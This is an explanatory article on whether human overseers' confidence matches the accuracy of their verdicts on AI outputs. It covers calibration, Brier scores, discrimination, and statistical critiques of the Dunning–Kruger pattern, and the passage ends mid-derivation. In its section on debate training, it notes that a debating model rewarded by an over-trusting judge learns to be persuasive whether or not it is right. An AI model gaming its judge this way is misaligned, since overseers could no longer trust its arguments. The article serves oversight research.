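# Measuring whether human overseers' confidence tracks the accuracy of AI outputs

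## What does it mean for an overseer's confidence to track accuracy?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what AI systems produce, either during training or before anyone relies on the output. An overseer is a person who judges whether an output is correct or acceptable, usually with some sense of how likely that judgment is to be right. This sense matters because an overseer who knows that a case is beyond them can pass it to someone else, but one who is wrong and feels sure lets the error through. Psychologists study such judgments as part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Much of the math used to measure their accuracy comes from weather forecasting, where people have long stated probabilities and then checked them against the actual weather.

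Suppose a law firm uses a language model to answer questions about contracts. A reviewer, Ada, reads 100 of the answers, marks each one correct or wrong, and writes down the percentage chance that her verdict is right. Specialists later check all 100 answers and find that 70 of Ada's verdicts were right. Whether her confidence tracked her accuracy depends on what the firm asked her to estimate and what kind of agreement it is looking for between her percentages and the results.

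### Four quantities that go by the name of confidence

Ada uses percentages to give her confidence in her own verdicts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected this kind of confidence rating in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, discussed each question with a language model, and then stated how likely their final choice was to be right.

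The firm might instead ask how likely the AI's answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured this and found that, on multiple-choice questions, people generally believed the models were more accurate than they were. For a single answer, this estimate also gives the overseer's confidence in their verdict. If Ada thinks an answer is only 20% likely to be correct, she rejects it and is 80% sure of her rejection. But an overseer's average confidence in their verdicts can't be calculated from their average estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose an overseer gives 50 answers a 90% chance of being correct and accepts them, and gives another 50 a 20% chance and rejects them. If 40 of the accepted answers and 15 of the rejected ones are correct, the AI was right 55% of the time, which equals the overseer's average estimate. The overseer's verdicts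 were right 75% of the time, while their average confidence in those verdicts was 85%, so they were overconfident by ten points about their verdicts even though they weren't overconfident about the AI.

A researcher may also ask the overseer at the end to estimate how many of the 100 verdicts were right. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* treats this estimate and the item-by-item ratings as two ways to measure the same thing. The two can give different results, though, since a person can correctly guess a total of 70 without any idea which 30 verdicts were wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, object to the single overall rating for a related reason. If someone rates themselves too highly, the rating alone cannot show whether they were unaware of their errors or merely reluctant to give a low mark.

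The last quantity is rank, or how well Ada thinks she did compared with other reviewers. *Skill and self-knowledge*, an experiment on reasoning puzzles, records errors about rank separately from confidence in each answer. Rank depends on other people's scores, so Ada may know that she scored 70 and still misjudge her rank because she doesn't know what her colleagues scored. The best-known finding in this area is the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most. It came from one-off self-ratings of this general sort, so it does not automatically apply to the item-by-item confidence that oversight uses.

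### Overconfidence, calibration and discrimination

Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the proportion right, when the difference is positive. Ada's percentages average 70% and she was right 70% of the time, so her overconfidence is zero. Calibration is stricter because confidence has to match accuracy at every level, so that about 70% of the judgments given 70% are right, about 90% of those given 90% are right, and so on. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Fleming and Lau call the general level of confidence "bias" and discrimination "sensitivity", and say that people often confuse the two when interpreting data.

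Two reviewers can have the same accuracy and average confidence but differ in how well their confidence identifies their errors. Ada and Ben reviewed the same 100 answers, and each gave 70 correct verdicts. Each wrote 90% beside 50 verdicts and 50% beside the other 50, so their confidence averaged 70% and neither was overconfident on average. Ada made 5 errors among the verdicts she marked 90% and 25 among those she marked 50%. Ben made 15 errors in each group, so his percentages don't help in deciding which verdicts to check again.

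Several formulas put numbers on this. For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the N judgments into groups by stated probability. Group k holds nₖ judgments, with a mean stated probability fₖ and a hit rate hₖ. The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ |fₖ − hₖ|

Ada's calibration error is 0. Ben's is 0.20, because he was right 20 percentage points less often than he expected when he was 90% confident, and 20 points more often when he was 50% confident. These errors cancel in the average, so his average overconfidence is zero.

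The Brier score works on single judgments. Let fᵢ be the probability that the overseer gave to verdict i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the mean squared difference, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this splits into three parts. With h for the overall proportion right,

Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (fₖ − hₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (hₖ − h)² + h(1 − h)

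The first part is squared calibration error. Forecasters call it "reliability", a term psychologists use for the consistency of test scores. The second part, resolution, measures how far the groups' hit rates spread around the overall hit rate, and more of it counts in the overseer's favour. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how many verdicts were right. The split is exact if all judgments in a group carry the same percentage. Wider groups leave a remainder, and the results then depend somewhat on where the group boundaries lie. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) removes this problem with a version of the split that is always exact. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so for a two-way question its figure is exactly twice the one used here.

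Discrimination can be measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Each point on the curve represents a confidence threshold and plots the share of right verdicts above it against the share of wrong verdicts above it. For Ada, a threshold just below 90% has 45 of her 70 right verdicts above it (64%) and 5 of her 30 wrong ones (17%). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgment carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, an interpretation that Li and Steyvers (2025) use in *Beyond Accuracy*. Ada's AUC is 0.74 and Ben's is 0.50, the value for pure chance. Li and Steyvers warn against confusing this with the usual AUC in machine learning, which measures how well a system separates two classes of object rather than its own right and wrong judgments. Fleming and Lau add that the AUC tends to rise as people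 get better at the task itself, so comparing AUCs is not enough to compare a strong overseer with a weak one.

Resolution and AUC usually agree, except when confidence is higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so predictions that are exactly backwards still earn the maximum. An overseer who was sure of every wrong verdict and doubtful of every right one would have excellent resolution but an AUC of 0.

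The table adds a third reviewer, Cleo, who was also right 70 times in 100 and wrote 70% beside every verdict.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right among verdicts at 90% | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | – |
| Right among verdicts at 50% | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | – |
| Right among verdicts at 70% | – | – | 70 of 100 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Calibration error (Brier) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
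| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ada and Cleo are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ by 0.04. Several oversight studies report a Brier score and call it calibration. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) does this for its human judges, as do Recchia and colleagues. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges' Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 over the course of a debate, which the paper describes as better calibration. That drop is almost exactly the gap between Ada and Cleo, so the judges could have produced it without any change in calibration, just by getting better at telling their good verdicts from their bad ones. A calibration plot, which sets hit rates against stated probabilities, is more direct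 evidence, though noise can distort it too.

In real data, confidence can do well on one of these properties and poorly on others. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined GPT-4.1's confidence in 554 of its decisions, 53% of which were right. Its raw confidence averaged 97%, which was 44 points too high. Applying the same mathematical correction to every decision brought this overconfidence to almost zero, but the ECE was still 0.16 and the AUC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62.

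In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's predictions after each of their own judgments, and finally worked alone. One group saw cautious probabilities from the AI, a second saw more certain ones, and a third saw only the AI's classifications. The first group's calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' did not change. But the first group gained no more in resolution or accuracy than the others. Its members had apparently learned to be less extreme in general, without learning which cells called for doubt. An overseer who improved in this way would give better calibrated probabilities, but their errors would be just as hard to find.

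### The calibrated overseer who catches nothing

An overseer can be perfectly calibrated just by knowing the base rate, here the proportion of AI outputs in a set that are correct. Suppose an overseer learns that a model is right 75% of the time and writes "75% likely to be correct" beside every answer. The overseer's confidence matches the proportion of correct answers, but the overseer accepts every answer and catches none of the errors. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that the only reliable forecast with no discrimination is a constant forecast at the base rate. So an overseer who is well calibrated and varies their percentages must be discriminating to some degree.

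Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe the base-rate forecast as one end of a range. Calibration always depends on how the cases are grouped. If all cases form one group, a forecaster can be calibrated by stating the overall frequency every time. Finer groups make the requirement stricter, until the forecaster has to give each case its true probability. Knowing only that an overseer is "calibrated" is therefore not enough to judge how much they know.

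The constant forecast can be hard to beat. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the language model had the right answer to exactly three of the four questions each participant saw. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time. If they had always adopted the model's answer and stated 75% confidence, they would have been right 75% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

Calibration error can mislead when it is the only measure used, and Resin gives an example from machine learning. One published method of correcting image classifiers had looked like the best available by that measure. On a test with 100 classes, it cut calibration error by more than 90%, but it also cut the share of images classified correctly from 78% to 48%.

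### Why a slider is not a probability

Many studies ask for confidence on a rating scale instead of as a percentage, and the ratings alone don't determine what percentage each point stands for. A typical item, as *Building worlds of your own* describes it, runs from 0 for "not confident at all" to 4 for "highly confident". Suppose an overseer answers 3 on average and is right 70% of the time. If 0 stands for no chance of being right and 4 for certainty, then 3 stands for 75% and the overseer is overconfident by 5 percentage points. But on a question with two options, a person who guesses with no confidence is still right half the time. If 0 therefore stands for 50%, then 3 stands for 87.5% and the overseer is overconfident by 17.5 points.

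Fleming and Lau make the same contrast, noting that a rating of 4 means little outside its experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often such judgments are correct. As *Reverse engineering of metacognition* explains, we can call people over- or underconfident based on their ratings only if we assume that they use the scale to report their probability of being correct. This is a strong assumption, because some people are nearly always "quite confident" and others seldom are, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* notes that participants can freely choose which part of the scale to use.

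The meaning of a confidence rating can depend on how judges are paid. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), an early debate experiment, gave judges a slider with seven positions, from complete confidence in one answer, through abstaining in the middle, to complete confidence in the other. Bonuses depended on the position and on whether the chosen answer was right. Under the first payment scheme, a judge who is right 75% of the time earns the most, about $60 over 200 questions, by always pushing the slider to the end. The researchers then changed the scheme to encourage abstaining. Under the new scheme, the same judge does best by moving the slider one notch from the middle, the weakest preference it can show. Anyone who read the end of the slider as "100% sure" would find 25 points of overconfidence under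 the first scheme, caused entirely by the bonuses.

Ratings still carry information about discrimination. The AUC uses only the order of the ratings, so a person's general preference for high or low numbers doesn't change it. *Measuring metacognitive performance* stresses this advantage. It holds within one person's ratings, but if researchers pool the ratings of many people, differences in how each person uses the scale get mixed up with differences in accuracy, and the pooled AUC may not describe any individual.

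Stated percentages can also mislead, because people may write 90% to sound competent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) addressed this by scoring each judge on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round of argument. Judges get the best expected score under this rule by reporting their true confidence. Before the penalty, a judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of about −0.88 by reporting 70%, but −1.10 by reporting 90%.

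### Where oversight depends on confidence

Michael and colleagues were working on scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before an overseer, called the judge, who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the AI is assigned an answer that is right half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge facing a good model can do well just by agreeing. A judge who always says "50%" is therefore calibrated when the answer is assigned, but may be far off in open consultancy. In red-teaming, people try to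 draw harmful or forbidden behaviour out of a system, and then have to judge whether they succeeded and how much they may have missed.

The simplest decision in all of these settings is whether to accept or reject an output. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this decision as a trade-off between two errors, because each further check makes the overseer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. The overseer's confidence determines when they stop checking.

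Escalation, passing a case to somebody better qualified, depends on confidence more directly. Suppose a specialist's review costs Ada's firm £180 and always finds the truth, while an undetected error costs £900. The firm should then escalate any verdict with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If it relies on Ada's percentages, it escalates 50 verdicts and misses 5 errors, for a total of £13,500. Cleo gives every verdict 70%, so the firm escalates all 100, for £18,000. If it relies on Ben's percentages, it escalates 50 verdicts and misses 15 errors, for £22,500. Ben's total is higher than Cleo's because 15 of the 50 verdicts he marked 90% were wrong, and the firm didn't escalate them.

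Even moderate discrimination is less useful than one might expect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that gives wrong answers 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, close to Ada's. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence of people and an AI, then used it to route each question to one or the other. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the routing could not identify those questions because the AI's confidence was much the same on its right and wrong answers.

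Confidence can also set the weight of a vote. If several overseers err independently, the best rule weights each verdict by the logarithm of its odds of being right. One verdict at 90% confidence then outweighs five opposing verdicts at 60%. This is the right result if the 90% is accurate, but otherwise the rule may let the most overconfident overseer decide.

AI training may use the judge's probability directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) bases the debating models' reward on the probability a judge assigns to each answer, not just on which answer wins. The judge is a language model trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although such a consultant is right only half the time. A debater or consultant rewarded by such a trusting judge learns to be persuasive whether or not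 it is right.

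## How can chance alone make the least accurate judges look the most overconfident?

The Dunning–Kruger pattern comes from four studies of Cornell University undergraduates in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). Kruger and Dunning gave the students a test, asked them how well they had done, and sorted them into quarters by score. In every study the bottom quarter overestimated themselves the most, while the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low among their peers. Hundreds of later studies have found the same pattern. Few people on either side of the dispute doubt that it exists, but they disagree about the cause, and chance is one possible explanation.

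### The Cornell studies

In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored each student by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Each student then placed their own ability to recognise what's funny on a percentile scale, where 50 means average. The second and third studies used 20-question tests of logical reasoning and grammar. The fourth used ten puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule. In these three studies, the students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table gives the averages for the bottom quarter of each group.

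| Task | Students in study | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

Kruger and Dunning attribute this to a metacognitive deficit: people with less skill are also worse at recognising their errors. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and, for the same reason, won't notice the mistake. They tested this by inviting the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study back, some weeks later, to grade five other students' tests. The top students' grades correlated 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. After seeing the other tests, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, which had been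 too low, but the bottom students didn't lower theirs.

After the card puzzles in the fourth study, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught them how to solve such puzzles, while the other half did something unrelated. Everyone then reviewed their own answers and marked which ones they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, the trained students correctly judged 9.3 of their 10 answers, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students. The trained students also lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

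### Regression and the better-than-average effect

People selected for an extreme score on one measure tend to lie nearer the average on any other imperfectly correlated measure, an effect called regression to the mean. If a researcher picks out the students with the lowest test scores, their self-estimates will be less extreme than their scores, and therefore too high. Kruger and Dunning expected critics to raise this objection, and they accepted that the effect was bound to happen. But they argued that regression alone should make the top quarter underestimate themselves as much as the bottom quarter overestimate themselves, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large.

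Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explained the imbalance by combining regression with the better-than-average effect, the general habit of rating oneself above average. (Krueger and Kruger are different psychologists.) Suppose regression puts the bottom quarter's estimates 31 percentile points too high and the top quarter's 31 points too low, and the better-than-average effect then adds 19 points to everyone's estimate. The bottom quarter ends up 50 points too high and the top quarter 12 points too low, a ratio of about four to one. The Cornell students placed themselves above the 50th percentile on average, by between 11 and 21 points depending on the study and the question. In Krueger and Mueller's own replication, the imbalance disappeared when they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. They also found no sign that any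 of the variables they used as stand-ins for metacognitive skill accounted for the link between low scores and inflated estimates.

The better-than-average effect concerns rank, but in oversight a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high would play the same part.

### A group of overseers with identical skill

Luck can produce the whole pattern even among overseers with the same skill and the same confidence. For example, a large number of overseers might each judge 20 AI outputs. Each has a 70% chance of being right about any output and states 75% confidence in every verdict, so all of them are overconfident by 5 points.

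Their accuracy scores will still differ, just as people who each toss a coin 20 times get different numbers of heads. The standard deviation of the scores is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. A researcher who sorts these overseers into quarters by score will find roughly the following.

| Quarter by score | Proportion right | Stated confidence | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
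| Bottom | 57% | 75% | +18 points |
| Second | 67% | 75% | +8 |
| Third | 73% | 75% | +2 |
| Top | 83% | 75% | −8 |

If the researcher gave the bottom quarter 20 fresh outputs, they would get 70% of them right on average, and their overconfidence would fall back to 5 points. So the original scores don't show that some overseers are poor judges who don't know it and others are excellent judges who are too modest. Longer tests reduce the problem slowly. With 100 outputs per overseer, the bottom quarter would still look 11 points overconfident and the top quarter 1 point underconfident.

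The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much luck could matter in the Cornell data. On the logical reasoning test, the average score was 12.9 out of 20. If all 45 students had been equally good, with the same chance on every question, luck alone would have put the bottom quarter at about 10.2 and the top quarter at about 15.6. The actual averages were 9.6 and 16.9. The students surely did differ in skill, and luck matters less on real tests, which mix easy and hard questions. Still, a 20-question test gives little evidence of which of them were weak. On the card puzzles, luck among equally good students would have given the bottom quarter about 3 right out of 10. They averaged 0.3, and everybody in the top quarter got all ten, so those students plainly differed in whether they could solve the puzzles.

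### The general case

Let T be an overseer's true hit rate, the share of verdicts they would get right in the long run. Their accuracy score A on a particular test is T plus some luck e. Their average stated confidence C depends partly on T and partly on other things, which we can call u:

A = T + e

C = a + bT + u

Here a is a constant that sets the general level of confidence, and b is how much confidence rises for each point of real skill. An overseer population with b = 1 follows its own differences in skill perfectly, while b = 0 means that better overseers are no more confident than worse ones. Assume for now that luck is unrelated to skill and to u, and that u is unrelated to skill. Since the only thing that C and A then share is T,

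Cov(C, A) = b Var(T)

Dividing by Var(A) gives the slope of the line that best predicts confidence from the accuracy score. The ratio Var(T)/Var(A) is the reliability of the score, λ, the share of its variance that reflects stable differences between people. So the slope of C on A is bλ. Apparent overconfidence is C − A, and subtracting A lowers the slope by exactly 1:

slope of C − A on A = bλ − 1

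When b = 1, the true relationship between skill and overconfidence is flat, but the measured slope is λ − 1, which is negative unless the test is perfectly reliable. In the equal-skill group, none of the variance in scores reflects skill, so λ is 0 and the slope is −1, its most negative value.

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, derive this bias in slightly different notation. They attribute it to using the same score to measure both skill and overconfidence. Bad luck lowers a person's score, so they look less skilled. It also widens the gap between their confidence and their score, so they look more overconfident. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, call this double use of the score "double-dipping".

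Suppose, more realistically, that overseers' true hit rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a test of 20 outputs, luck then adds as much variance to their scores as skill does, so λ is 0.5. Even if each overseer knew their true hit rate and stated it exactly, the slope would be −0.5. The bottom quarter would score about 52% but state about 61%, so they would look 9 points overconfident. With 100 outputs, λ rises to 0.83 and the slope flattens to −0.17.

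Some tests in this literature were much less reliable than that. Feld and colleagues report that when Krueger and Mueller tested people twice, the two scores correlated 0.56 on the easy test and 0.17 on the difficult one. If we take those correlations as the reliabilities, even people who knew their own skill perfectly would have produced slopes of −0.44 and −0.83.

### Why correcting for reliability isn't enough

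Kruger and Dunning replied to Krueger and Mueller in the same journal. According to Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, they agreed that an unreliable test could contribute to the pattern but argued that it couldn't fully explain it. When they estimated the reliability of their tests and corrected for it, much of the pattern remained. Dunning later repeated this correction with other colleagues. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022), he still lists the fact that the effect survives such corrections among the main evidence that it is more than an artefact.

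According to Feld and colleagues, the later correction divided the slope of overestimation on performance, bλ − 1, by the test's reliability, λ. This gives b − 1/λ instead of b − 1, where b is the true slope of confidence against accuracy. If overseers know their own skill perfectly and sit a test with a reliability of 0.5, the true slope of overestimation is 0, the raw slope is −0.5 and the "corrected" slope is −1, so the correction doubles the error. The correction has to divide the raw slope of confidence against accuracy, bλ, by λ to get b, and then subtract 1.

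But even a correct adjustment leaves b − 1, which is the critics' main point. Reliability concerns only the luck in the test score, whereas regression happens between any two imperfectly correlated measures, however precise they are. McIntosh and Della Sala illustrate this with height and weight. Both can be measured very accurately, yet the shortest people in a group are, on average, less extreme in weight than in height. Similarly, b will be below 1 whenever self-estimates are imperfectly correlated with skill and don't vary more than skill does. Replication Index argues that the two sides confused these two sources of regression from the start, and that the answer to the first has been mistaken for an answer to both.

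In a 2002 simulation, which Replication Index also describes, Ackerman and colleagues generated 500 pairs of random numbers with a correlation of 0.19. One number in each pair represented knowledge and the other represented self-reported knowledge. The quarter with the lowest knowledge scores averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean on knowledge but only 0.21 below it on self-report. The knowledge scores had no separate luck component to correct for.

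Dunning has replied that calling the pattern regression merely relabels it, because one still has to explain why people's views of their performance are so loosely related to the performance itself. That is a fair demand, since a b far below 1 does mean that people's confidence is a poor guide to how good they are. But a metacognitive deficit also requires weak performers to know less about themselves than strong performers do, and a low b is just as compatible with everyone having an equally vague idea of how good they are.

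A low b can arise even when everyone reasons well. Suppose an overseer knows that colleagues are right 70% of the time on average, and has some rough evidence of being worse than that. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between the evidence and the 70%. If everyone estimates this way, weak overseers will overestimate themselves and strong ones will underestimate themselves. Yet the overseers who say 65% can still be right 65% of the time, and so be well calibrated. Both results can hold because calibration sorts judgments by stated confidence, while the quartile plot sorts people by score. In *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), the statistician Andrew Gelman similarly recommends evaluating predictions by plotting the actual results against the predicted ones, not the other way round.

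Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is better evidence for their view than any of these corrections. The students had already taken the test and were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so regression gives no reason for the trained ones to change their estimates more than the untrained ones did. The experiment shows that people who learn how to solve a problem can then recognise that they got it wrong. It is less clear that this explains the quartile pattern in general. The bottom quarter averaged 0.3 right out of 10, which suggests that most of them were applying the same mistaken method throughout, and Dunning reports that the effect is most pronounced when people hold a systematic misconception. His example is someone who calculates compound interest as if money grew in a straight line and is quite sure of the wrong answer. An overseer with a settled but mistaken belief about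 contract law could be similarly sure of a wrong judgement, whatever their overall skill.

Kruger and Dunning also reported that differences in metacognitive skill statistically explained the link between low scores and inflated estimates. They measured that skill by counting how many answers a student correctly marked as right or wrong. A student who marked all ten as right would get a metacognitive score equal to their test score, so the two measures overlap by construction. Later tests try to separate them.

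### When overseers can sense their own luck

The derivation assumed that luck is unrelated to confidence. This is reasonable if people predict their scores beforehand, but overseers usually state their confidence after seeing each output, when they may know something about how lucky they have been. Feld and colleagues deal with this by splitting luck into a part people know about and a part they don't. After an exam, a student can tell whether the questions happened to suit their preparation, but not whether their guesses were right.

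In the notation above, u and e are now correlated. Let κ be Cov(u, e)/Var(e), the share of luck that feeds through into confidence. Then

slope of C − A on A = bλ + κ(1 − λ) − 1

If overseers sense all of their luck, κ is 1, and those with b = 1 show the correct slope of 0. If they sense none of it, the measured slope is again bλ − 1. The measured slope differs from the true one, b − 1, by (1 − λ)(κ − b), so luck exaggerates the Dunning–Kruger pattern when κ is smaller than b and hides some of it when κ is larger. Feld and colleagues think that people usually know some of their luck but not all of it. In that case, the bias could go in either direction if weaker overseers really are more overconfident, and it always creates a false pattern if they aren't.

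Item-by-item confidence doesn't solve the problem, even when it is perfect. Suppose the overseers who are all right 70% of the time have a 40% chance of knowing the answer for any output, and otherwise guess with even odds. They always know whether they are guessing, so they write 50% when they are and 100% when they aren't. These overseers are perfectly calibrated and have real discrimination. Some will draw a batch with many outputs they know about, and their average confidence will rise to match. But they can't tell which of their guesses were right, and the guesses account for most of the luck. Of the variance in whether each verdict is correct, 0.06 comes from whether the overseer knew the answer and 0.15 from whether their guesses were right, so κ is 0.06/0.21, or about 0.29.

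The least accurate quarter of this group averages 57% accuracy and 66% stated confidence, so it looks 9 points overconfident. The most accurate quarter averages 83% accuracy and 74% stated confidence, so it looks 9 points underconfident. Yet everyone in both quarters correctly judged their chance of being right on each verdict.

### Random numbers, and what they leave standing

Several critics have made this point with simulated data. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) used random numbers to model a data set of paired scores and self-assessments from 1,154 people who had answered science questions. Eric Gaze, a mathematician on the team, describes the result in *Debunking the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2023). The researchers gave 1,154 fictional people a random test score and a random self-ranking from 1 to 100,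 then divided them into quarters by score. On average, people in the bottom quarter outperform only 12.5% of the group. Because the self-rankings are random, they average about 50 in every quarter, so the bottom quarter appears to overestimate itself by about 37.5 percentile points.

Blair Fix makes the same point in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022) using two unrelated random variables, x for the score and y for the self-estimate. A plot of y against x is a shapeless cloud, but y − x falls steeply as x rises because x is subtracted from y. In the terms used above, b is 0 and the slope is −1. Fix concludes that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology.

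The first reader to comment on the essay objected that if self-estimates bear no relation to scores, then people know nothing about how well they did, which is surely a failure of self-knowledge. In data without the effect, everyone's estimate would equal their score. Dunning similarly replies that the misjudgments remain "regardless of what may be producing" them, even if noisy self-judgment is the only cause. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those with a D+ or worse on their final exam had expected, on average, a B−. Gelman agrees that even if regression explains everything, it is worth knowing that low scorers overestimate how well they will do.

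The reply is right that a random self-estimate is a bad one, but the simulation doesn't specify whether the scores measure skill or luck. If the fictional scores stand for stable skill, the bottom quarter really does overestimate itself by 37.5 points, and a firm that chose reviewers by these self-rankings would choose badly. If the scores are luck, as in the group with identical skill, the low scorers are as skilled as everyone else, so they aren't overlooking a deficit, and next month they will do just as well. One of Gelman's commenters draws the same distinction, noting that a low score caused by measurement error understates a person's true ability. In both cases, neither the simulated low scorers nor the high scorers have any insight into how they did. This is why McIntosh and Della Sala can describe the Dunning–Kruger pattern as strong and still deny that it provides real evidence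 of a metacognitive deficit.

Real self-assessments are far more accurate than random ones. In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017) examined 1,154 real participants, whose average score was 73.6% and whose average self-rating was 74.8%. About two-thirds of them rated themselves within 15 points of their actual score, and only 5.3% overestimated it by more than 30 points. Yet a quartile plot of the same data shows the familiar pattern, in which the bottom quarter's self-ratings are well above its actual performance.

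Participants who don't try can add to this effect. In *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) compared 11,229 science test scores and self-ratings with the same number of simulated random guesses. They estimate that at least 90% of the participants took the task seriously, and that people who were guessing could account for nearly all of the gross overestimates. Someone who answers a test at random gets a low score, and a self-rating chosen at random will usually be higher, partly because so little of the scale lies below that score. Paid reviewers who click through a batch of AI outputs would produce the same pattern in an oversight study, and a researcher who saw only the quartiles could easily mistake their inattention for overconfidence.

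## How do bounded scales and task difficulty distort the comparison?

The limits of the scale also distort estimates from overseers who take the task seriously. An overseer who got 5% of verdicts right can underestimate that score by at most 5 points but overestimate it by up to 95. One who got every verdict right can't overestimate at all. So imperfect estimates tend to be too high near the bottom of the scale and too low near the top, regardless of how well overseers know their own accuracy.

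### How a ceiling turns noise into underconfidence

Suppose overseers have a true hit rate of 95%, but half of them have an impression of it that is 10 points too low and the other half have one that is 10 points too high. The first half write 85%. The second half would write 105%, but the scale stops at 100%, so they write 100%. The average is 92.5%, which makes the group look 2.5 points underconfident even though the errors in their impressions cancel out.

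If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the true hit rate is h, let d = (100 − h)/σ. The ceiling then lowers the average estimate by

σ[φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With σ at 10 points, the loss is 4 points for a hit rate of 100%, 2 points for 95% and less than 0.1 for 80%. So a ceiling matters a lot close to it, and hardly at all further away unless the noise is large. A floor raises estimates in the same way.

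When overseers choose between two answers, the confidence scale usually starts at 50%. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, fitted a model of noisy reporting to almost 40,000 such judgments and estimated the standard deviation of the noise at about 14 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated person with this much noise would, by the formula above, write 56% on average when guessing and 94% when certain, with the upward and downward biases cancelling at 75%.

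The direction of the distortion depends on how researchers group people. A reader commenting on *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* points out that someone who predicts a score of zero can't do worse than predicted. If people are grouped by their estimates instead of their scores, the scale's bounds therefore make low estimates look too low and high estimates too high, which is the opposite of the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

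### The Dunning–Kruger pattern as a boundary effect

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that the bounds explain the whole pattern. They studied 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their mark out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within 3 points. After shifting each year's predictions so that their average matched the average mark, they assumed that a student with mark x has an intended prediction

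y* = x + ε

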